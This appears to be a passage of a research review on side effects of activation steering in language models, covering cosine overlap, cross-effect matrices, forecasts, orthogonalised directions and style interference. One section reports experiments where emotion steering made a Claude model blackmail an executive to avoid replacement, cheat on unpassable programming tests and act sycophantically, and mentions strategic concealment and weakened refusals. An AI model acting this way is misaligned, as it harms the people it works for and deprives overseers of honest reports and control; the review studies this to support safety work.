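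The researchers looked for the same structure in the embedding matrix of Google's Gemma 3 models, which holds each token's vector before any layer has processed it. They built a direction for each of 28 scales by averaging the vector differences within ten pairs of antonyms, such as "great" and "awful". They then measured how closely the vectors of 301 survey words aligned with each direction. These alignments correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

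Many pairs of scales were nearly orthogonal, but many others had cosines of 0.1 to 0.3. Pairs with higher cosines also tended to have more strongly correlated ratings in the survey, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two measures in the model with 12 billion parameters.

Whitening the vectors to remove the overlap between scales, as Park and colleagues had proposed, reduced the average match between word positions and human ratings by about 20 percent. This suggests that the overlap is not only noise, since removing noise should not make the positions less accurate.

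Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the overlap affects what a model does by moving a word along one scale and asking the model about another. For example, they moved the vector for "winter" toward "beautiful", then asked whether the model associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". Each shift was 35 percent of the length of the word's vector, and they rescaled the shifted vector to the original length. They measured the side effect as the change in the probability of "kind" relative to "cruel", averaged over words, antonym pairs and both orders of the two answers.

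Side effects rose in proportion to the cosine between the two scales. In the smallest model (1 billion parameters), moving words along one scale shifted the answers on the most closely aligned scales by about 10 percentage points. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma models, but the relationship held there and in Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The overlap between the directions for beauty and kindness looks more like part of what the concepts mean than like a mistake caused by the choice of antonyms. "Beautiful" is a more positive word than "ugly", and "kind" is more positive than "cruel", so subtraction leaves positivity in both directions. An uneven share of men left maleness in the direction for French in the same way. A researcher can correct that by balancing the French texts, but it is hard to think of two words that differ in beauty and are equally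 positive.

### How the cross-effect matrix works

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied a model's behaviour rather than its ratings of words. They listed 67 chat assistant behaviours, such as showing empathy, asking for clarification and refusing borderline requests. For each one, they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts that expressed or suppressed the behaviour and took the difference of means at a layer near the middle of the model. They did this for Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

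A cross-effect is the measured change in one behaviour when researchers steer a different one. The cross-effect matrix has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour. To fill the row for initiative (volunteering suggestions the user did not ask for), researchers steered the model toward and away from initiative at five strengths. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times each, for a total of 1,920 answers across the five strengths. The prompts included vague requests, broken code, angry customers and borderline harmful questions, because a model can show empathy or refuse only when a prompt calls for it.

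A second language model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt and behaviour, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength, then averaged the slopes over the prompts. Multiplying the average slope by the range of strengths gives the total change. If empathy scores rose steadily from 2.0 at one end of the range to 2.3 at the other, the cross-effect of initiative on empathy would be 0.3 points.

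The researchers used only directions that reliably changed their intended behaviour as sources, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models, but they measured side effects on all 67 behaviours. Two matrices built from separate halves of the prompts agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a judge from another model family gave similar scores. In a small control experiment, steering with a random direction changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at several times the normal strength.

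### One pattern behind most of the side effects

Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs showed a statistically significant cross-effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma 3 4B came from steering toward clear explanations of policy, which raised initiative by 1.09 points. Some behaviours also had far more side effects than others. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

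A single pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in each matrix. It ranges from terse answers to elaborate ones with more initiative, more examples and more careful teaching. Steering one of these behaviours tended to move the others too. But about half of the significant side effects stayed largely the same when the researchers removed this pattern.

The judge's scoring did not produce the pattern. When the judge scored ordinary answers from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern explained only 9 to 10 percent of the variation. Differences in answer length accounted for at most 19 percent of the cross-effects.

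The prompts used to find the directions are a more plausible cause, though Ong and colleagues did not test this. Most of the 67 behaviours add something to an answer, such as an example, a caveat or a question. A prompt that expresses one probably also calls for a fuller answer than a prompt that suppresses it. Subtraction would then leave some elaboration in nearly every direction. On the separability view, this shared elaboration is a confound rather than a link between behaviours.

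### How much the cosine explained

To test the cosine, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the cross-effect from the cosine, then applied it to behaviours they had left out. The line explained 6 percent of the variation in those behaviours' cross-effects in Gemma 3 4B, 1 percent in Gemma 3 12B and 19 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Whitening raised the two Gemma figures to 22 and 23 percent but lowered Qwen's. Someone who has not yet measured the side effects would therefore not know whether to whiten.

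Removing the component that the directions had most in common had equally inconsistent effects. It raised the figure for Gemma 3 12B from 1 to 23 percent but lowered it for Qwen from 19 to 3 percent. The common component had hidden useful differences between directions in Gemma, but it had supplied nearly all of the predictive value in Qwen.

Some researchers check the safety of a new steering direction by comparing it with the direction for refusal, and treat a low cosine as a sign that steering will not affect refusals. This check also failed, because the cosine with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals in any of the three models.

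Similarity between the written descriptions of the behaviours predicted side effects even less well. Its rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.07 to 0.10, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. This seems to be only weak evidence against the view that spillover follows meaning, because a description captures a concept only roughly. For example, initiative means going beyond the request and minimal answering means sticking to it. Their descriptions are about the same thing, but steering toward one suppresses the other.

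A more direct test of association covered 26 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers calculated which behaviours tended to rise and fall together in ordinary answers, then used this to predict how steering one behaviour would change the others. These correlations explained none of the variation in steering's side effects for behaviours they had left out.

### When A raises B but B lowers A

Because the cosine between two steering directions is symmetric, it must predict the same effect whichever behaviour is steered. Ong and colleagues found that in 18 to 26 percent of pairs where steering toward each behaviour significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When the researchers split the prompts into random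 halves, the effects still had opposite signs in nearly all of the opposite-sign pairs.

An asymmetry like this can arise in a single layer if the direction that steers a behaviour differs from the direction that reads it, so it need not be evidence for the one-way links that the spreading view predicts. Sadeghi and Becker found such a difference between directions for truthfulness and sentiment.

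Suppose that the first dimension of a vector stands for detail and the second for hedging. Let A be thoroughness and B the disclosure of uncertainty, with these steering directions v and reading directions r:

v_A = (1, 0) and r_A = (1, −0.9)

v_B = (0.6, 0.8) and r_B = (0.5, 0.8)

Steering toward thoroughness adds only detail. Steering toward disclosure adds some detail and more hedging. An answer reads as thorough if it has detail and does not hedge, and it reads as disclosing uncertainty if it hedges and, to a lesser extent, if it has detail. The effect of steering one behaviour on the reading of another is the dot product of the first one's v with the second one's r:

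| | Change in thoroughness (A) | Change in disclosure (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering toward A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steering toward B | 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12 | 0.3 + 0.64 = 0.94 |

Steering with either direction changes its own behaviour as intended, but steering with v_A also raises behaviour B by 0.5, while steering with v_B lowers behaviour A by 0.12. The cosine between v_A and v_B is 0.6, which predicts an increase in both cases. No later layer has to carry activity from one concept to the other.

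The asymmetry in the example arises because r_A and r_B depart from v_A and v_B in different ways. If every r were the matching v multiplied by the same symmetric matrix P, the two effects would be v_A · Pv_B and v_B · Pv_A, which are always equal, even though the reading directions could still differ from the steering directions. Whitened cosines have this form, so they cannot predict opposite signs either.

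Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) also found one-way effects in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. They studied five kinds of request that a model might refuse, such as requests for scams, sexual content or copyrighted text. For each kind, they found the two directions along which the model's activity varied most between prompts urging it to comply and prompts urging it to refuse. They then removed these directions from the activity and measured how much the model's preference for "REFUSE" over "COMPLY" changed on the other kinds of request.

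In Gemma 2 9B, removing the directions for deceptive requests had a large effect on requests for sexual content, but the reverse effect was small. Overlap between the directions helped to predict which kinds of request could affect each other, but it predicted the size of the effect poorly. Across pairs and layers, the correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was about 0.35 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.21 in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a Mistral model showed a different trend. In several models, the effects tended to be larger when the removed directions were close to those most involved in whether the model refused or complied.

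Separate steering and reading directions would explain this too. Sharma and colleagues measured every kind of request by the same choice between two words, so all five probably have much the same r. The effect of removing a direction v then depends mostly on v · r, whichever kind of request they measure. If v · r is 0.8 for the deceptive-request direction and 0.1 for the sexual-content direction, removing the first will affect requests for sexual content far more than removing the second affects deceptive requests, whatever the cosine between the two directions.

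### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the two kinds of direction separately and accounts for the layers in between. It needs only the steering direction and between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers from the model. Filling the whole matrix took about 128,000 steered answers per model.

For every behaviour j, they trained a probe r_j to predict the judge's score from the model's activity four or five layers after the one they steered. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the activity at this later layer from the activity at the earlier one. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

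(Wv_i) · r_j

Wv_i is an estimate of what the steering direction becomes by the later layer. In the example of thoroughness and disclosure, W leaves every vector unchanged.

The next table compares the forecast with simpler methods. Each number is the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of steering a behaviour.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
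|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of descriptions | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| v_i · r_j, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Wv_i · r_j, the full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Limit set by noise in the measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast was better than the plain cosine in every model, but still far from the limit. In the Gemma models, most of the gain came from using a probe for the measured behaviour instead of its steering direction. In Qwen, most of it came from W.

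The researchers also tested whether the forecast could predict if a side effect would be an increase or a decrease. It got the sign right for 68 to 78 percent of the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. But the plain cosine got 66 to 75 percent right on its own largest predicted tenth, and the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance.

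Neither method predicted the size of the effects well. Some behaviours respond to almost any steering, so the choice of which behaviour to measure alone explained 34 to 49 percent of the variation in size. The choice of which behaviour to steer alone explained 5 to 15 percent.

The probes were the weakest part of the forecast. When the researchers steered the model and used the real change in activity in place of Wv_i, the rank correlations barely improved, except in Gemma 3 12B. Also replacing each probe with a direction fitted to the measured side effects of other steered behaviours raised the rank correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70 for behaviours left out of the fitting. A single direction can therefore predict much of how a behaviour responds to steering, but that direction differs from the one that best detects the behaviour in ordinary text.

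The gain from W is only weak evidence that activity spreads between concepts, because W describes how activity at two layers varies together in ordinary answers. Suppose that texts about bread usually mention butter, and that the model represents both concepts at the earlier layer and copies them to the later one. Bread at the earlier layer would then help predict butter at the later layer, so W could link the two even if no block had passed activity from bread to butter.

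### Emotions and themes in stories

A third experiment found that side effects follow the distance between concepts, but it measured distance differently. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening and disgusting the story was so far. They compressed the six ratings into a two-dimensional map and placed each emotion at the average position of the passages that scored highest on it. Distances between emotions on this map correlated at 0.93 with distances based on people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotion words are.

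Steering toward sadness raised the model's ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. In general, steering toward one emotion tended to move the ratings for nearby emotions in the same direction. Across pairs of emotions, the correlation between distance on the map and the effect of steering had a magnitude of 0.65. For story themes such as tragedy and adventure, the magnitude was 0.42. Distance did not predict the effects of steering in a third set of concepts, chosen to be unrelated.

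Emotions that the model rates alike in ordinary stories also tend to move together under steering. This doesn't test whether cosine similarity predicts side effects, because the map comes from the model's ratings and not from the angles between steering directions. Each set also has only six concepts, which gives 30 ordered pairs of different concepts, so the figure for themes in particular is uncertain.

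Bigelow and colleagues also found that later layers can cancel the effect of steering. When they steered along a probe's direction at a single layer, the change faded within a few layers and did not reach the model's answer, so they had to steer at seven layers at once. Steering along the difference of means worked at one layer and had smaller side effects than the probe direction, but its strongest effect on the intended concept was also smaller.

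### Why the results differ

The depth of the intervention does not explain why the results conflict. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline changed the vectors before the first layer, and Ong and colleagues steered almost halfway through the model. But Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the word experiment inside the network, with 360 words and 32 scales. They steered 30 percent of the way through a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and halfway through one with 70 billion. The cosine still predicted both the direction and the size of the side effects. The side effects were much smaller in the larger model, but so were the effects on the intended scale.

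The choice of model does not explain the difference in results either, because both groups tested Gemma 3 12B. On that model, the cosine tracked the side effects between scales but explained 1 percent of the variation between behaviours.

A more likely reason is that the steering and reading directions are nearly the same for words but not for behaviours. In the word experiments, the model chose between two antonyms, and antonyms of the same kind had also defined the steering direction. If r_B equals v_B, then v_A · r_B is the cosine between A and B. Ong and colleagues took their steering directions from prompts and their readings from a judge's score for a whole answer, so the two could differ much more.

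Steering a behaviour also gives side effects more ways to arise. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the activity only at the word they were asking about, and the model answered with a single word. Ong and colleagues steered at every token of the prompt and the answer, and each token the model produced became input for the next. An early change, such as starting with a list of caveats, could affect the rest of the answer in ways largely unrelated to the angle between two directions.

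The 67 behaviours are also more varied. Scales and emotions each vary mostly along two or three dimensions, such as how good something is, while the behaviours varied along about 30 in ordinary answers. The cosine may predict side effects well among concepts that share a few dimensions but poorly in a mixed list. That would fit *Stories in Space*, where distance failed as a predictor for the unrelated concepts.

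The results are closer than the headline figures suggest. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to 42 percent of the variation, and one of 0.42 to 18 percent, but these figures describe only the pairs that the researchers used to calculate them. The best version of the cosine explained 23 percent of the variation for new behaviours. A straight line from cosine to effect also has the same slope for every behaviour, so it cannot account for some behaviours responding to steering much more than others. The cosine predicted the sign of the effect, where this matters less, about as well as the full forecast did.

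Asymmetry explains only part of why the cosine is a weak predictor of side effects. If the two effects have opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of mutually linked pairs, a symmetric measure must predict one of the two signs incorrectly in each of those pairs. It could still predict the correct sign for 87 to 91 percent of the effects in mutually linked pairs.

The word experiments are good evidence that the directions for related concepts overlap because their meanings do. The side effects were graded and correlated with the cosine, which correlated with human ratings. But neither study separately reports how steering each concept in a pair affects the other, so they do not show whether the effects are symmetric, as overlap alone would predict.

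The behaviour experiment gives this view less support, since neither the descriptions of the behaviours nor how often they ordinarily occur together predicted the side effects. If the contrasting prompts added elaboration to most of the directions, the largest pattern in the matrix would be the kind of error that the separability view describes. The opposite signs fit the spreading view, but they also appear without any spread in the example of thoroughness and disclosure. To show that activity spreads, researchers would have to find the intermediate concept and block it, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

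### Making the directions orthogonal

A more direct way to test whether overlap between directions causes side effects is to remove the overlap. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered two models toward each of five personality traits, then made the five directions orthogonal to each other. With the original directions, a Llama model steered toward openness scored 3.1 points higher on openness and 3.5 points lower on neuroticism than when it was steered away from openness, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the orthogonal directions, it scored 2.9 points higher and 3.0 points lower. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* similarly reports that removing the overlap changed behaviour very little for sets of traits in three model families.

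If overlap between the steering directions were the main cause, the effect on neuroticism should have nearly disappeared. It could remain if the reading direction for neuroticism differs from its steering direction, or if later layers connect the traits. Removing the overlap can even make a side effect worse. In the thoroughness and disclosure example, removing the component of v_B along v_A leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when rescaled to unit length. Steering along this direction lowers thoroughness by 0.9 instead of 0.12, because the overlapping component had added detail that offset most of the hedging.

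## Whether steering can be kept to one concept

Making the personality directions orthogonal left most of the side effects in place, so removing overlap may not be enough to keep steering to one concept. Finding a method that works matters most when the side effect is misconduct. For example, steering Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation made it more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to blackmail.

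### How the emotion directions were made

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions for 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its internal activity over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. This gave one vector per story. To get the direction for an emotion, they averaged the vectors for its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.

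Every emotion had the same 100 topics, which keeps differences in topic out of the directions.

The directions still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral conversations and found the orthogonal directions u₁, u₂ and so on along which it varied most, taking enough of them to account for half the variation. They then removed these from each emotion direction v:

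v' = v − Σₖ (v · uₖ)uₖ

The main findings were much the same without this step, so confounds of this kind probably don't explain them. But a confound that comes with the emotion itself can't be found using neutral conversations. If stories about desperate characters contain more crimes than stories about calm ones, the direction for desperation may still partly represent crime.

The directions were arranged much as people arrange emotions. Fear was close to anxiety, and joy and sadness had a negative cosine. The main pattern of variation ran from panic to joy and accounted for 26 percent of the total. Across the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human study, this pattern correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second pattern correlated at 0.66 with ratings of intensity. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar circular arrangement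 in one Llama and two Qwen models.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since simple word vectors might show the same structure. But it means that related emotions still overlap after the cleaning, so steering toward "desperate" also steers toward what unpleasant emotions have in common.

### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

To test whether the directions affect what the model does, the researchers wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model which it preferred in every pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, putting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

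They then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities, using a strength of half the average length of an activity vector, and did not steer it for the rest. The direction for "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the direction for "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities had equal ratings before steering, the model would then choose the steered one about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 percent with "hostile".

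Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's natural activity had predicted the model's preferences. Reading and steering therefore agreed much better than they did for the chat behaviours Ong and colleagues tested. But steering on the words that describe an option may also change what the model takes the option to be. Steering "format data" towards bliss could make the model interpret it as a different option instead of making the same option more attractive.

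Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes how steering affected misconduct. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned from a company's emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of such scenarios. Steering toward desperation raised this rate, and steering toward calm lowered it. The released model rarely behaves this way.

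The two directions had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that emotion directions influence sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

A general shift toward unpleasantness can't explain these effects. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant, but steering toward desperation and steering away from nervousness both increased blackmail. Moderate steering toward anger also increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. In Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, steering toward pleasant emotions increased destructive actions and steering toward unpleasant ones reduced them, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's report on that model.

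The model's tone did not reliably reveal these effects. When the researchers steered it away from calm, it cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Steering it toward desperation increased cheating just as much, but its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical.

### Association or the normal role of an emotion

It is debatable whether a model's cheating after it is steered toward desperation counts as spillover. A model that predicts stories has to predict that desperate characters take risks that calm ones avoid. On this account, the effect on cheating is part of the model's representation of desperation. Removing it would be like removing the part of the chimpanzee direction that marks chimpanzees as apes.

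Steering a model toward desperation could also increase wrongdoing through association. If desperate characters often appear in the same stories as crimes, the model could link the two as people link "stork" and "baby". Steering should then increase wrongdoing even when the wrongdoing serves no purpose. If desperation instead acts as a motive, as it does in stories, steering should increase wrongdoing mainly when honest options have failed.

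Some of the evidence fits the second account better. In one programming task, activity along the direction for desperation rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Different emotions also led to different kinds of misconduct, which a general link between bad feelings and bad behaviour would not explain. But the blackmail and programming tests both gave the model a reason to misbehave, so they can't show how desperation affects a model that has no such reason.

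*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises another possibility, that the model represents its situation in much more detail than emotion words can express and the emotion directions capture only the part that resembles human feelings. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview used sparse autoencoder features, but not emotion directions, to analyse episodes in which the model strategically concealed what it had done. Peiris proposes measuring activation along the emotion directions in those episodes too. If it doesn't change while the concealment features are active, the representations that matter for safety lie outside the emotion directions, and a monitor based on emotions would miss them.

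*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* gives a simpler explanation of how emotion steering changes behaviour. Shifting the model's activity along an emotional dimension makes some output words more likely, and those words lead the rest of the answer toward a particular behaviour. This could happen without anything that functions like an emotion. The calm reasoning that led to cheating shows that the words need not be emotional, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

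### Steering one autoencoder feature at a time

Emotions are a difficult test of isolation because it is unclear how separate they should be. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used four concepts that can vary independently: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and topic (news, science, fantasy or something else). They generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar that labelled each one for all four concepts, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

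The features looked well separated at first. Most carried information about only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Simple probes identified the concepts even better than the features did, unless two concepts almost always occurred together in the training sentences. A probe for one concept did no better than chance at identifying the others.

The researchers then steered with the feature that best matched each concept value, such as past tense or positive sentiment. They set it to five times its highest activation in the training sentences and used probes at the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept. Let D(i→j) be the change in the log-odds of j when they steered feature i. They calculated two scores:

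selectivity of feature i = |D(i→i)| / Σⱼ |D(i→j)|

independence of concept i = |D(i→i)| / Σⱼ |D(j→i)|

Selectivity is high if a feature changes little besides its own concept, and independence is high if few other features change that concept. Both scores leave out other values of the same concept, because a sentence can't become more positive without becoming less negative. A score of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the unintended ones together.

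| Type of autoencoder | Average selectivity | Average independence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a ReLU | 0.25–0.31 | 0.23–0.32 |
| Keeps only the k largest activations | 0.45–0.84 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Trained on differences between pairs of sentences | 0.29–0.50 | 0.37–0.72 |

The ranges cover both models and two sets of training sentences. Every average is below 1, although the best single scores were 1.29 for selectivity and 1.67 for independence. The sums include seven to nine concept values, so a selectivity of 0.3 means the typical side effect was about 40 percent as large as the intended effect.

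Positive sentiment and science had a correlation of 0.1 in one set of sentences and 0.9 in the other, but the pattern of side effects was similar in both. The correlation affected only the autoencoders, because the language models had already been trained. This suggests that the correlation in the data used to find features was not the main cause of the spillover. It doesn't show whether concepts that occur together in a language model's own training data become linked in that model.

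When the researchers steered two features at once, the sum of the two separate effects explained 98 to 100 percent of the variation in the combined effect. This result is consistent with directions that overlap, or with later layers that pass on a fixed share of a concept. It is less consistent with a step that needs two concepts together, such as combining "Texas" and "capital" to get "Austin".

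If the separability view is right, crowding should cause side effects like these between seemingly unrelated concepts, but the effects should shrink as features improve. Choosing a better type of autoencoder helped, though not enough to isolate most concepts. Steering at five times a feature's normal maximum may have pushed the models into states that ordinary text never produces, so the scores may be worse than they would be with weaker steering.

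### What orthogonal personality directions cost

Bhandari and colleagues compared several ways of removing the overlap between personality directions. The strictest version that treated all five traits alike made the cosine between every pair of directions practically zero and preserved 83 to 94 percent of each direction's original signal, but the steering effects barely changed. In the Llama model, the average effect on the intended trait stayed at 3.1 points, and the average of the largest side effects fell from 3.1 to 2.9. In a Mistral model, the effect on the intended trait fell from 2.4 to 2.3 and the largest side effect from 2.6 to 2.2.

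On the five-point scale, the difference between steering toward a trait and away from it can't exceed 4 points. The measured effects are so close to this maximum that a weaker direction could still produce nearly the same score. The experiment might have missed a benefit or drawback that would appear at lower strengths. A single language model also judged all five traits, and it may have tended to rate open, agreeable characters as less neurotic regardless of what they wrote.

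Fluency fell more than steering strength did. Its score dropped from 5.0 to about 4.4 for steering toward openness and from 3.8 to about 2.8 for steering away from it. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the shared components help the model write fluently. But the original scores came from an earlier study by the same group, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the drop.

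In another version, the researchers made the directions orthogonal one after the other, and steering the Llama model toward conscientiousness then lowered conscientiousness by 3 points. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the traits, but subtracting the overlap can't reverse a direction, because what remains still points partly the original way. More likely, the software returned some directions with the opposite sign, which the researchers could have corrected by multiplying those directions by −1.

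The earlier study, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), found that making trait directions strictly orthogonal did more harm, greatly weakening steering. The researchers therefore removed overlap only between traits whose cosine exceeded 0.5. The directions for agreeableness and neuroticism had a cosine of −0.55. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* instead found that directions for the same five traits were already nearly orthogonal, while those for a loosely chosen list of traits overlapped much more. The amount of overlap to remove may depend on which traits researchers choose and how they find the directions.

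In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, but steering toward nervousness changed carelessness less than it changed nervousness. *PERSONA* treats this as a sign that steering is well targeted, but simple overlap predicts the same result, since a cosine of 0.60 would make the side effect 60 percent as large as the intended effect.

Steering several traits at once is a further problem because each direction changes the activity that the others act on. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains each new direction on activity that already includes the earlier ones. Without this step, the model matched the intended combination of traits much less often. The method helps directions work together, but it does not stop a single direction from changing traits it was not meant to change.

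### Choosing the least disruptive change

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the target direction v unchanged and instead chooses how the activity moves. Its method, COAST, scales v and the activity h to length 1 and fixes the cosine c between v and the steered activity x. Many vectors have this cosine with v, and COAST searches for the one that disturbs other features least.

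If another feature has direction f, its reading changes by f · (x − h). Squaring this change and averaging it over all other features gives

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. This makes it costly to move along directions in which the activity is usually large. COAST starts from the shortest rotation toward v and adjusts x in small steps that reduce the damage while keeping its length and its cosine with v fixed.

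Suppose that a text is about trains and that the network has three dimensions. Trains lie along (0, 1, 0), bread along (1, 0, 0) and butter along (0.5, 0, 0.87). A researcher wants a bread reading of 0.6:

| Choice of x | Bread | Butter | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortest rotation: (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| No change to butter: (0.6, 0.72, −0.35) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 |
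| Least damage, with butter and trains weighted equally: (0.6, 0.76, −0.24) | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Protecting butter completely makes the text less about trains. The method finds a compromise, but it can't leave everything else as it was.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models by steering one behaviour and measuring accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At the same steering success rate, accuracy was up to 20 percent higher with COAST than with plain addition. COAST slowed the models by 0.9 to 4 percent. But the shortest rotation did almost as well. Averaged over a range of steering strengths, switching from it to COAST changed the success rate by between −0.7 and +2.1 percentage points and accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.3. So most of COAST's advantage over plain addition seems to come from keeping the length of the vector fixed, not from protecting particular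 features.

In one Qwen model, the calculated damage had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on every benchmark. But the comparison covered different steering strengths, and stronger steering both raises the damage and lowers accuracy. Many other measures of disturbance would show a similar correlation, so the result is weaker support for the formula than it looks. The benchmarks also don't test related concepts, so a model could keep its mathematics scores even if steering it toward sadness also made it angrier.

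### The concise agent that seems less expert

Some side effects may arise in the answer itself, where no change to the internal directions could prevent them. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three chat models to answer in a given style, such as concise, friendly or polite. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, then compared each answer with one written without a style instruction. It chose the concise answer as more expert 25.6 percent of the time and as more helpful 23.2 percent of the time.

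A short answer has less room to show what its writer knows. The instruction to be concise may therefore remove evidence of the model's expertise without reducing the expertise itself. In that case, the answer would have to be longer to seem expert again.

Length does not explain every case. A later version of the study gave all answers the same target length and left out "concise", but asking for a friendly style still made answers seem less professional. Friendly answers contained more words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", along with good wishes and offers of help. Some pairs of styles also affected each other in opposite ways. In everyday conversations, asking a model to be helpful made it seem more outgoing, but asking it to be outgoing made it seem less helpful.

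Cho and colleagues then tried to undo such side effects. They asked for both styles in the prompt, steered toward the lost style, or trained models on answers to the combined prompt. The training taught the model either to imitate these answers or to prefer them to answers written for the original style alone. Where the original instruction had strengthened an unwanted style, they reversed the correction to weaken that style.

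All four remedies weakened the intended style on average. The researchers counted a case as a failure if the intended style crossed the 50 percent mark. Steering failed in five of twelve cases, while asking for both styles failed in only two of sixteen. A user who can ask for what they want may not need to steer.

### What to measure before relying on steering

A user can check whether a direction is likely to work before steering with it. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between contrasting examples pointed the same way and when the two sets of examples were well separated along the direction. These checks help predict whether steering will work on the target, but not what side effects it will have.

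Finding side effects requires steering the model and measuring other behaviours directly. The tests should cover concepts closely related to the target, concepts that seem unrelated, and conduct such as cheating and honesty. They should also cover refusals whatever the target is, because researchers have found that steering toward harmless concepts can weaken refusals. It is better to measure each behaviour at several steering strengths, since moderate and strong steering toward anger had opposite effects on blackmail. Actions need separate tests from tone, because steering toward desperation increased cheating, sometimes without showing in the text.

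Some of the changes may result from any disturbance to the model, whatever the concept. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic controlled for this by steering with directions from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. It steered at a tenth of the average length of an activity vector, roughly the highest strength at which the share of strange outputs stayed negligible. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) limited steering to strengths at which the text stayed coherent and compared the results with those from random directions.

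A fair test of a remedy must also compare side effects when the target changes by the same amount. Suppose a direction raises sadness by 2 points and anger by 1, and a refined direction raises them by 1.5 and 0.75. The refined direction has less spillover, but the original might give the same result at three-quarters strength.

The figures for the remedies come from different experiments and aren't directly comparable, but they show the drawbacks of each remedy. The style figures are average changes in how often the judge preferred the answer over one written without a style instruction.

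| Remedy | Change in side effects | Change in effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
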